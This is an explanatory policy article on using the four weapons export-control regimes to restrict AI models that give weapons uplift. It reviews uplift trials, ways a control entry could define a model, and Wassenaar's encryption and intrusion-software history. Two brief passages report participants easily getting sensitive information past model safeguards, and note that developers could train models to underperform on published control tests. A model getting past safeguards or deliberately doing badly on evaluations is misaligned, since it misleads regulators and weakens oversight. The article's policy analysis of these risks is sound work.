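# Export-control regimes as a means of limiting AI help with weapons development

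## The four regimes and the problem of AI weapons uplift

Export-control regimes are informal groups of states that agree on common lists of sensitive goods, software and technology, and on guidelines for licensing their export. Four of them deal with weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear weapons, and the Australia Group covers chemical and biological ones. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers rockets and drones that could deliver any of these, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and civilian items that have military uses. The regimes' founders were thinking mainly of reactor parts, chemicals and rocket engines, not AI models that help users plan weapons. Whether the regimes could restrict such models depends on how the regimes work and on how much help the models actually give.

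### From listed item to licence

Export controls begin with a control list, where each entry describes an item by its technical parameters. The entries can be very narrow. In 2025, for example, the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group amended their entry on turboexpanders, machines that chill gas by expanding it, to change the range of outlet temperatures and add helium. Many entries cover dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civilian and weapons uses. "Technology" here means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, so instructions can need a licence just as a machine can.

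All four regimes leave export licensing to national governments. If a German firm wants to sell a listed fermenter to a laboratory abroad, for example, it first applies to the German licensing authority, where officials consider the buyer, the stated use and the chance that someone will divert the machine to a weapons programme. No regime takes part in that decision, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group states that it neither approves nor denies exports.

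Listing an item restricts exporters much more in some regimes than in others. Australia Group members refuse a licence only if they have a particular concern about diversion, according to *Australia Group (AG)*, a reference entry by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation. For the core nuclear items, the importing government must give formal assurances of peaceful use and accept international safeguards. The MTCR is stricter still about its most sensitive category, which includes complete missiles able to carry 500 kg over 300 km. Members start from a strong presumption of denial whatever the purpose of the sale, and they may not export factories that make these items at all. A proposal to "put AI models on a control list" therefore leaves most of the policy open, because it could mean anything from some paperwork to something close to a ban.

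When a government refuses a licence for a listed dual-use item, it notifies the other members, who are supposed to consult it before approving the same sale. National customs officers, investigators and courts enforce the controls against smugglers and careless firms. The MTCR has no compliance or verification provisions, and if one member doubts another's conduct, the two governments discuss it directly.

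Lists always miss something, so governments also use catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item because of its suspected end use or end user. MTCR members agreed in 2003 that all of them must have such controls, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its version in 2004. Catch-all controls are attractive for AI because nobody has to define a dangerous model in technical terms first. But somebody has to know or suspect what a particular customer intends to do, and a company with millions of users it has never met seldom will.

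### Where the regimes came from and who belongs

India's 1974 nuclear test showed that a state could misuse nuclear technology transferred for peaceful purposes. The main suppliers began to meet, forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 they published guidelines for items designed especially for nuclear use. They added a second set for dual-use items in 1992, after Iraq had run a clandestine weapons programme largely by buying equipment that the first set did not cover. The group's *Participants* page lists 48 governments. It is the only one of the four regimes that includes both Russia, a member from the start, and China, which joined in 2004.

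The Australia Group also began as a response to Iraq. In 1984 a United Nations mission investigated Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran, and it became clear that Iraq had obtained much of its material from the international chemical industry. Several governments responded with their own licensing rules, but buyers tried to exploit the differences between them, so Australia proposed that the governments harmonise the rules. Fifteen participants met in Brussels in June 1985, and the group began to deal with biological weapons as well in 1990. Its members now include 42 countries and the European Union, but not Russia or China. In its latest plenary statement, the Australia Group (2026) names Russia, Iran and North Korea among the countries whose chemical and biological activities worry its participants.

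The G7 countries formed the MTCR in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, and in 1992 its members extended this aim to systems for delivering chemical and biological weapons. The regime has 35 members, including Russia, which joined in 1995. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* records that China has agreed to apply the guidelines, but its application for membership remains under review.

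Wassenaar has the oldest roots. From 1950 to March 1994, CoCom, a committee of Western-aligned states, kept militarily useful technology from the communist countries. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, CoCom's 17 members negotiated a successor that would no longer target the Eastern bloc. They reached agreement in December 1995, and the new body adopted its founding document the following July. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 participating states, including Russia, once the main target of CoCom's controls, but not China.

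| Regime | Began | Subject | Members | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear material, equipment and technology; related dual-use items | 48 governments | Yes | Yes, since 2004 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical precursors, pathogens and toxins, related equipment, software and technology | 42 countries and the EU | No | No |
| MTCR | 1987 | Rockets, drones and other unmanned delivery systems, with their parts, software and technology | 35 countries | Yes, since 1995 | No |
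| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1995–96 | Conventional arms; dual-use goods and technologies | 42 countries | Yes | No |

All four decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a change to a list.

### Political commitments and national law

None of the regimes rests on a treaty or legally binds its members. Members make political commitments, which affect exporters only once a government writes them into national law (or, for the EU's dual-use list, once they are written into EU law). That takes time. The Wassenaar states agreed on their 2025 changes in early December 2025. The European Commission announced an EU list aligned with three regimes' 2025 decisions in mid-September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The EU list therefore did not require authorisation for the newly added items for at least nine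 months after the Wassenaar decisions.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group gives its members even more leeway. According to slides it presented in New York in May (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026), each government may act on the yearly notice of changes or wait for the International Atomic Energy Agency's official publication, which comes every three years. The agency published the decisions of 2023, 2024 and 2025 together on 21 April 2026, so a member could have left a 2023 change out of its law for more than two years without breaking a commitment. Such a delay hardly matters for turboexpanders, but it would matter for AI, because developers replace their best models several times in that period.

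The one binding obligation beneath the regimes is UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004. It requires every state, whether or not it belongs to a regime, to maintain domestic controls, including export controls, against the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. The resolution prescribes no control list, and in practice the regimes supply much of the content. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the MTCR both present their guidelines as a way for a state to meet its duties under the resolution, and many countries outside the Australia Group use its lists. Albania and Montenegro formally declared their adherence to those lists in 2025, the first states to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015. If a regime added an AI entry to one of these lists, many states outside the regime could therefore adopt it too, though slowly and at each government's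 choice. The resolution does not cover conventional arms, so it does not support Wassenaar's lists in this way.

### What AI adds to a weapon-maker's abilities

Weapons uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's or group's ability to develop a weapon, beyond what their other means allow. A chatbot that repeats a public textbook adds little for someone who has a search engine, even if the transcript looks alarming. Researchers therefore measure uplift by giving one group a model and a similar group only the internet, then comparing the results.

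Early trials found little uplift from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 produced at most a mild, statistically non-significant gain, and a RAND exercise in which attack plans written with AI were no more viable than those written without it.

Results from newer models depend heavily on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments difficult problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts working without it on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. Nearly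 90% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The advantage shrank in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use AI plus the internet or the internet alone, and taught them only about safety and the use of AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of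 0.74 to 2.62 is compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. People with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps, but both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Both teams studied biology, and they used models from around the middle of 2025. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study for Amazon. They recruited 527 non-experts to write attack plans for fictional scenarios, some with an unreleased model and some with a search engine, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which were which. An improvement counted as material if it was statistically significant and reached at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for plans revised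 with the model's help. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Experts judged the instructions in 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans to be of expert level, the highest share of the four weapon types, but the chemical plans still showed no material uplift overall. Apparently, good instructions are not enough, or people can find enough of them elsewhere. Amazon then retrained the model and tightened its filters, and the model no longer crossed the thresholds when retested. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are expert guesses about what would have happened.

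Developers' own risk assessments of the strongest models are more worrying. Anthropic judged in 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5.1, which it offers directly only to vetted users, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic wrote that the earlier Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced actors if it had no safeguards. Anthropic sells the models it is judging, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, urged it to run more tests with human participants. Anthropic's judgments need not contradict the laboratory trial, because they concern newer models and more knowledgeable users. The biosecurity review suggests that people with some university biology may gain more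 than complete novices, since they can ask better questions and spot bad answers.

The choice of baseline is also shifting. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which 20 participants planned the reconstruction of a virus with either the new Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The report concludes that neither offers material uplift to novices. With only 20 participants and one large outlier, the trial cannot support so firm a conclusion, and without an internet-only group it could not measure what either model adds to a search engine. Still, an export-control official would want this comparison with a rival's model. When nuclear suppliers consider adding an item to their dual-use list, they ask how many other suppliers exist and whether a control would have a significant effect. By that standard, a model that adds nothing to what a foreign competitor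 already provides is a poor candidate for control.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as high if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. The 1.4-fold estimate for 2025 models is far below fivefold, but it is weak evidence about models released a year later.

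### Which regime for which weapon

AI help with chemical and biological weapons falls under the Australia Group, whose lists already include software and technology. Most of the evidence on uplift concerns these weapons. Participants at the group's June 2026 plenary discussed artificial intelligence and noted both benefits and risks. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025) had called for the group to give work on AI priority, arguing that Australia should not wait for a catastrophe as governments had in the 1980s.

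Nuclear weapons fall under the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Gupta and colleagues found no meaningful uplift from AI in this area, but their scenario was about acquiring and smuggling nuclear material, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI can help design a bomb.

No regime focuses mainly on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, although they are the only domain in which the Amazon study confirmed material uplift. The nuclear group comes closest to covering them. In 2002 its members widened their guidelines to counter the diversion of nuclear exports to terrorists, but its catch-all control applies to items intended for a "nuclear explosive activity", which radiological weapons do not involve.

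The MTCR would cover missile and drone design, and Wassenaar would cover other conventional weapons. None of the trials above measured uplift in either area. Wassenaar is also the natural regime for cyber capabilities, since its members already control certain items connected with intrusion software, the programs used to break into computers. There is little doubt that AI models have such capabilities. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far higher than its Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits, though a high score for a model working alone does not show how much it would help a human attacker.

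In all these areas, export controls apply to transfers across a border, with a few exceptions. The attacker in most of the Amazon scenarios was a lone man with $7,500. If such a man lives in the same country as the company whose model he uses, and the model runs on servers there, his questions and the model's answers ordinarily involve no export.

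## How an AI model could be written into a control list

The regimes' lists contain many entries for software and technology, so some AI models may already need an export licence. Whether a particular model needs one depends on a few definitions, most of which suit machine tools and missile parts better than AI.

### The tests that apply today

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) combines the entries of all four regimes into a single EU text with ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, each with separate sections for software and technology. "Software" means programs, which are sequences of instructions that a computer can execute. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, fit this definition badly because they do nothing until other code reads them. An exporter who sends weights together with the code to run them is clearly sending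 software, but a file of weights alone looks more like "technical data", a form of technology. The regulation's examples of technical data include "models" and "algorithms", though the drafters presumably had engineering models in mind. Technology also has to be specific to some product, and it is hard to name one for a general chatbot's weights.

Some entries name a type of software and give its technical parameters. Otherwise the usual test is whether somebody "specially designed or modified" the software for a listed item, and governments do not all interpret that phrase the same way. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines "specially designed" very narrowly. Equipment counts as specially designed for a missile only if it has no other function or use. Hardly any AI model would qualify, since even a highly specialised language model can still do other tasks,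 such as writing a letter. The annex defines "modified" more broadly, as software that somebody has intentionally changed to suit a specified purpose, even if it may still suit others. This reasonably describes fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset.

American exporters use a two-step test to decide whether an item is "specially designed". The test comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses US dual-use exports. It first catches any item whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance, along with software for use in or with a listed item. It then releases several kinds of software, including general-purpose programs whose developers had no particular product in mind. The developer has to prove this with documents from the time of development, such as marketing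 plans, patent applications or contracts. A general chatbot should easily qualify for this release. Because the release depends on what the developer intended, a chatbot could qualify even if it were excellent at designing weapons. The US rules for weapons themselves, in eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed*, use the same "peculiarly responsible" wording.

The main test for technology is whether it is "required", meaning the portion specifically responsible for reaching the controlled performance. BIS gives the example of a product that needs a licence only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Production methods A, B and C together get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E takes the speed past 400. Only D and E are "required", so only they need a licence. The test is broader for core nuclear items and missiles, where technology need only be "directly associated" with a listed item.

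If a chatbot can explain all five methods, its explanation of A is uncontrolled, but its explanation of D may be controlled technology unless D is already in the public domain. Civilian uses would not exempt D, because required technology stays under control even when it also applies to unlisted goods. The chatbot itself is still hard to classify, since D is a tiny part of what it has learned. The "required" test applies to individual pieces of information, and the developer cannot remove D from the model's weights and license it separately.

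### Algorithms, training data and trained models

Kolja Brockmann applies these tests in *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* (2026), a paper for SIPRI, an armaments and disarmament research institute. He finds that basic machine-learning algorithms would be almost free of control, because they have so many applications that they would rarely count as "required", even for a finished model that is controlled.

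Training data is harder to classify. Raw data doesn't enable any particular use, but developers select, label and package it, and each step tends to reveal more about what they want the model to do. The purpose of a collection of labelled images of armoured vehicles, for instance, is fairly easy to infer. These choices shape the trained model's weights, so Brockmann suggests that exporters review the stages of development for signs that the data or model enables a controlled item to perform its function. Arms producers often make this review easier by preparing their own data or commissioning a proprietary dataset.

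Brockmann is mostly concerned with AI that goes into weapons and surveillance systems, and his method suits such AI well because it is built for a particular purpose. The method is much less help with weapons uplift, because the models in the uplift trials were general products whose developers would have preferred them to contain no information about weapons. He accepts that controls cannot cover all transfers of widely applicable data and models "without causing serious disruption to AI development and commercial trade".

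He suggests that governments could specify which end uses of AI should trigger controls, perhaps including integration into fully autonomous weapons, and publish guidance on when a model counts as "required" technology or "specially designed or modified" software. They could also extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and buyers. He further suggests adding entries to the Wassenaar or EU lists for specific sensitive technologies such as facial recognition, with parameters that would help exporters classify the associated data and models. Guidance looks like the easiest of these measures, since a government can publish its own interpretation without waiting for anyone else. But guidance can only clarify the existing tests, and a general chatbot is not controlled under them.

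### Four possible entries and three models

A regime would therefore need a new kind of entry to control AI models that could help with weapons development. Its drafters could define a model by the computing power used in training, by its function, by its training data or by its measured capability. Three examples illustrate the differences: a large general chatbot; a protein-design model such as ESMFold2, which predicts protein structures and designs proteins that bind to disease targets; and a hypothetical language model that an engineering firm has fine-tuned to design rocket motor cases, which are on the MTCR's list.

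| Basis of the entry | General chatbot | Protein-design model | Model fine-tuned for rocket motor cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's tests | Not controlled | Not controlled, unless made for a listed item | Probably controlled |
| Training compute above 10²⁶ operations | Controlled | Not controlled | Depends on the original model |
| Function | Depends on the wording | Controlled if the entry names protein design | Controlled if the entry names the component |
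| Training data | Not controlled | Controlled if the entry covers biological sequences | Controlled if the entry covers missile data |
| Measured capability | Depends on the test | Probably not controlled if tested alone | Controlled if a test for the component exists |

Today's tests would probably cover the fine-tuned model, but this is not certain. The MTCR's first software entry, for example, covers programs for the "use" of missile production facilities, and "use" means operation, maintenance and similar activities. Design software would be covered only if an entry mentioned development or if the software counted as technology.

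A general note in the EU control list overrides the software entries in nine of the ten categories, exempting software that is in the public domain or on open sale to anyone. A new AI entry, whatever its basis, would need an explicit exception to this note to cover models available in either way. Encryption software already has such an exception for products on open sale.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model. For most language models a simple approximation is good enough:

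operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers. Tokens are the small units it reads in training, such as fragments of words or letters of a genetic sequence. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two to process the token (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so only these active parameters count.

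Training a chatbot with 1 trillion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁶, operations. Evo 2, a model of DNA, was the largest fully open biological model at its release in February 2025, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*. Its larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 9.3 × 10¹², or about 2.2 × 10²⁴, operations. That is about 1/46 of the chatbot's total, so a control-list entry with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not cover Evo 2.

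Protein models are likely to stay below a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations for a long time because they have less training data. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target binders* (2026) reports that ESMC, the language model behind ESMFold2, was trained on approximately 2.8 billion protein sequences. If an average sequence has 300 amino acids and each is one token, a single pass through the data is 840 billion tokens, and a model would need about 20 trillion parameters to reach 10²⁶ operations in that pass. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as more specialised protein models such as AlphaFold.

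Lowering the threshold enough to cover Evo 2 would also cover many modest chatbots, most of them no use to a weapon-maker. A chatbot with only 22 billion active parameters, trained on the same 17 trillion tokens, would have used as much training compute as Evo 2.

Compute is still an attractive criterion because the developer knows the figure, or can work it out, before anyone has tested the model. The European Commission chose it for the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI products rather than exports. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* quotes the Commission's explanation that compute combines the number of parameters and training examples in one figure that is "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate". The Commission's test for a general-purpose model requires both 10²³ operations and an ability to generate language, images or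 video, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that specialised models above the threshold are excluded. That exclusion makes sense for a law aimed at general models, but in an export control it would leave out the biological tools that worry many people most.

Another weakness of a compute entry is that it does not measure the fine-tuned model's specialisation in rocket engineering, the one feature that makes it interesting to a missile programme. Fine-tuning the trillion-parameter chatbot on 100 million tokens of rocket engineering takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, 170,000 times fewer than the original training. Under the AI Act, the law firm Freshfields explains, a company that modifies a model is assumed to have changed it significantly if it uses more than a third of the original compute. The rocket model falls far below that threshold. If drafters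 counted the original training as well, the rocket model would need a licence, but so would the ordinary chatbot it came from. If the rocket model were built from a small model instead, neither would need one.

Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for RAND, Sytsma (2026) describes how the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall after it is first demonstrated, as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. Better algorithms are the main difficulty for a threshold because they let later developers reach the same capability with fewer operations and stay below it. Cheaper hardware lets more developers exceed the threshold, including many whose products aren't dangerous. A regime could revise the threshold, but its members may take years to put the revision into law.

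### Function

An entry could define a model by what it does, as the lists already do for some software. "Intrusion software", for instance, is software that is specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's defences, and that extracts or alters data or makes the device run instructions supplied from outside. The definition excludes debuggers and some other legitimate tools. A biological entry could likewise specify a purpose, an action and a set of exclusions.

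The action named in a control entry determines how much legitimate research the entry covers. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* sorts models by what they do. Tools that design new molecules make up about half of its database, and tools for genetic modification another 13%. An entry on "biological design" would therefore cover well over half of the field, including ESMFold2, and nearly all of that work is ordinary medicine and biology. A much smaller group of models predicts the properties of pathogens, such as how transmissible or drug-resistant a virus with a given sequence would be. An entry limited to that function would be easier to defend, but it would not cover ESMFold2, and vaccine researchers also have good reasons to want such predictions.

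General models are hard to write into a control list because they have no single function, which is why Epoch puts frontier chatbots and broad biological models such as Evo 2 in a separate mixed category. Whether an entry covers them depends on its wording. An entry for models "specially designed" to predict pathogen properties would exclude a chatbot, however well it predicts them. The broadest term in the MTCR annex is "capable of", which covers anything suitable for a purpose even if nobody configured it for that purpose. The annex gives the example of an ordinary military-specification memory circuit, which would be "capable of" operation in a guidance system. An entry with this wording would cover the chatbot and every other model that can do the task at all. It would in effect be a capability test that doesn't specify how to measure the capability.

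Defining a control by function works best for a specialized model, such as a chatbot fine-tuned to develop rocket motor cases. An entry for software "designed or modified" to develop those cases would cover the fine-tuned model but not the original chatbot. However, the entry would do little to limit AI help with weapons development, because a buyer could download a general model and fine-tune it at home.

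Narrow entries disturb little trade. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, found that US controls on AI software at the time were narrow, covering only niche models with closed weights. She argues that any future controls should be narrow too, to balance security against the cost to American firms. This is sound advice for most dual-use goods, but it is harder to follow with general models, which are worrying because their capabilities are broad.

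### Training data

The United States has already tried a rule based on training data, though it applied to reporting rather than exports. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes a White House executive order that required developers to report on their safety and security measures if they trained a model on "primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10²³ operations. The order, since revoked, neatly addressed the gap in the compute approach by giving biological models their own threshold, which Evo 2 would exceed about 22 times over.

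The word "primarily" would exclude a chatbot from the entry even if its training data included a large share of the world's published biology, because most of the data would still be other text. Yet written explanations of laboratory methods may help a novice more than billions of raw sequences. The entry would cover a model of harmless plant proteins but not a chatbot that can troubleshoot a virus experiment.

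Drafters could write the entry to cover models trained on particular data, such as the sequences of listed pathogens or the results of experiments on how they spread. The entry would then not cover the plant model. It would also give developers a reason to leave the data out, which may be its most useful effect. That protection would be incomplete if a user who has the weights could get the data and train the model on it. For the rocket model, the relevant data might already be controlled technology, and the firm would then need a licence to send the data abroad, whether or not the model itself was controlled.

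Checking is difficult because nobody can reliably identify all of a model's training data from its finished weights, so officials would have to rely on the developer's records. This could work, since BIS already uses development documents to decide whether software is "specially designed", but a foreign company that modifies the model may keep no records or produce false ones. Regulators could also look at the businesses that sell training data. In 2026, Lawfare criticized US policymakers for concentrating on chips and ignoring these firms completely.

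### Measured capability

The fourth approach comes closest to the actual concern. An entry could cover any model that gives more than a stated amount of weapons uplift, regardless of its size or its developer's intent.

Control lists have always used measured performance, but even a simple threshold needs detailed measurement rules. The best-known MTCR threshold is a range of 300 km. To keep measurements consistent, the MTCR annex specifies a full load of fuel and, for rockets, the trajectory that gives the greatest distance. The annex excludes operational restrictions from the calculation, so a manufacturer cannot escape control by promising to fly the rocket only short distances. Testers would similarly measure an AI model at its best, with good instructions, suitable tools and its safeguards switched off. That seems right for an export of weights, since the new holder may be able to remove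 the safeguards, but it would overstate the danger of a model that the developer keeps on its own servers behind working filters.

AI testers have no measure as settled as distance. Mid-2025 models gave novices a large advantage on biology problems at a computer but no clear one in the laboratory, so an entry that covered "significant uplift" would have applied to them under only the first test. The drafters would have to specify the task, the participants, the comparison group, the margin and what else the participants may use. ESMFold2 alone gives a novice designs and predictions but no laboratory training, and might well be judged harmless. But NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) reports that AI coding agents have matured in ways that lower the barriers to computational biology. A chatbot that can run the protein model for its user may provide uplift that neither provides alone, and it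 is unclear which of the two should then need the licence.

Someone would have to run these tests. For ordinary goods, the exporter usually classifies the item and can ask the authorities for a ruling when in doubt. This works because the parameters are easy to check. One US entry covers valves that are at least 5 mm in nominal size, have a bellows seal and are made of or lined with certain metals, and an inspector can check all this with a ruler and a materials certificate. An uplift trial, by contrast, is a research project, and developers may well have released a better model by the time it ends.

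Developers could run the tests, since they have the models and already run many tests like these, but they would then be deciding whether their own product needs a licence. Private evaluators have less of a stake in the result, provided that the developer does not choose and pay them. A government laboratory would probably have to run the nuclear weapons tests, because outsiders should not have the knowledge needed to mark the answers. Each government would need its own testing body or would have to trust another member's. Unless members agreed to accept each other's results, the same model could need a licence in France but not in Japan.

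Testing AI models for a control list requires secrecy, which controlling valves does not. Exporters can comply with a control list because it is public, but good test questions have to stay secret. If they were published, developers could train their models to do badly on them, and some of the marking guides would help weapon-makers. A list could publish the type of test and the pass mark but withhold the questions, though a small company could not then tell by itself whether its model was controlled.

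Models would also need frequent retesting. BIS's definition of "space-qualified" equipment notes that a successful test of one item does not qualify others in the same model series unless they are tested too. AI would need a similar rule, because a developer could otherwise submit a weaker version for testing and export a stronger one. An update can also change the test result in the other direction, as it did for Amazon's model.

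Because testing is expensive, regulators could use the cheaper criteria to decide which models to test. Testers could examine general models above a certain level of compute, and biological models with a listed function or certain kinds of training data. Only models that failed would need a licence. The controls would still miss small general models and any model that became dangerous through later fine-tuning. But most developers could classify their models from their own records, and the testers would have a manageable number to examine.

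## What happened when Wassenaar controlled encryption and intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement's members have already controlled two kinds of software that raised many of the same drafting problems as AI. The first is encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Wassenaar took over these controls from CoCom. In 2013, members added entries related to the second kind, intrusion software.

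### Encryption and the 1998 key-length limits

During the Cold War, armies, diplomats and spies were the main users of strong encryption, and CoCom's members controlled it as a military technology. In 1991 they exempted software that was in the public domain or on open sale, including encryption software, but the United States kept stricter rules and treated encryption as a munition until 1996. Wassenaar's members began with both the control and this general exemption. Global Affairs Canada's *Notice to Exporters* explains that they controlled encryption products of any key length unless the general exemption or a specific one applied. In *preliminary Wassenaar details from three countries*, a message to a mailing list, Taylor (1998) reported that Australia's signals-intelligence agency had always considered the general exemption an oversight, and that Australia had already stopped applying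 it to encryption.

By the late 1990s people were using encryption to shop and bank online, so Wassenaar members needed a way to separate everyday products from sensitive ones, and they chose key length. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 56-bit key has about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ values, and a 64-bit key has 256 times as many.

On 3 December 1998, at a meeting in Vienna, the members lifted export controls on all encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits and on some consumer goods, such as DVD products and cordless phones. They also ended the general exemption for mass-market encryption, which now needed a licence if its keys were longer than 64 bits. Public-domain software stayed exempt. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a campaign group, thought this exemption would protect at least the free version of PGP, an encryption program.

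This agreement lifted controls on weak encryption but tightened them on strong encryption in ordinary software, so the governments and engineers who described it in opposite ways all had a point. The German government called it a relaxation, according to *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998), and was pleased that members had not required "key recovery", which gives the authorities a way to obtain users' keys. American officials were pleased to have closed a loophole for mass-market products. In the IAB's *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998), two of the internet's main engineering bodies deplored the new limits on encryption software.

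The thresholds were already low when members agreed on them, so companies could freely export only encryption that a well-funded government could break. Five months earlier, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, had used a purpose-built machine to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that speed, an equivalent search for a 64-bit key would take about 20 months, but a large intelligence agency could afford more than one machine.

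### Source code in the American courts

Several American programmers argued that the controls violated their right to free speech. Philip Karn got permission to export a textbook on cryptography, but the State Department refused to let him export a disk containing the book's source code. A federal judge sided with the government in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. A district court agreed with him that source code is speech, and in May 1999 two of three appeal judges held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion to stop someone from publishing.

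That ruling set no lasting precedent because the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing could take place. In April 2000, a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether national security justified the controls.

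### Relaxation, and what remains

The US government was refusing very few licences by this time. In the 1999 fiscal year it approved 1,517 applications for encryption exports, worth about $3.7 billion, and denied 20, worth about $13 million. It returned another 212 without a decision. Companies probably lost more to delays, paperwork and sales they never attempted than to refusals.

In January 2000 the United States put the 1998 agreement into its rules and went further, freeing most retail products of any strength while keeping a review of strong encryption for foreign governments. It also let people post public source code online if they notified the authorities. Wassenaar members soon dropped the 64-bit limit on mass-market products, which Taylor had reported they would review after two years. In June 2002 BIS changed the American rules to match, making mass-market products with keys longer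 than 64 bits eligible for the exemption.

The 56-bit threshold is still on the list, but practically every modern product exceeds it. Whether a product needs a licence now depends on the exemptions, which cover most consumer software. Companies still need authorisation for much specialised equipment. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), EU governments granted individual licences worth €5.5 billion in 2024 for information-security and code-breaking items, 16% of the value of all individual licences. The EU also has a standing authorisation for certain encryption exports, so exporters who meet its conditions do not have to apply each time.

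Encryption controls were later applied to spyware, a use nobody had planned. In August 2012 the British government told Gamma International, which sold the spyware FinSpy, that it needed a licence to export the product outside the EU. The official letter, quoted by Export Law Blog, said this was because FinSpy was "designed to use controlled cryptography". By then FinSpy had been on the market for six years, according to Privacy International, a British campaign group. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that Gamma had neither applied for nor received a licence. Officials could demand one only because of how FinSpy protected its data, since no entry on the control list covered what it did to the people it spied on.

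### The 2013 entries

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and campaigners found that Western companies had sold surveillance systems to several of the governments involved. European members discovered that firms from their own countries had supplied internet-monitoring systems to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, and according to WTTL (2013), a trade newsletter, this led to the French proposal on network surveillance. A separate British proposal covered software that takes over a computer or phone. Members adopted both at their plenary of 3–4 December 2013.

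Intrusion software is defined as software that evades a device's defences and then takes its data or changes how it runs. Members chose not to control intrusion software itself because, according to Wassenaar Arrangement slides, every instance is different and every infected device would be a potential export violation. For example, a traveller could have broken the law by taking a laptop with a virus abroad. Members instead controlled the systems and software that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. These include the control system that a spyware company typically sells to a government, which officials use to infect phones and collect data from them, but not the program on the victim's phone.

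Members added a third entry, for "technology" to develop intrusion software. This entry covered knowledge about the infecting program itself, and it caused much of the later trouble because defending computers requires the same knowledge as attacking them.

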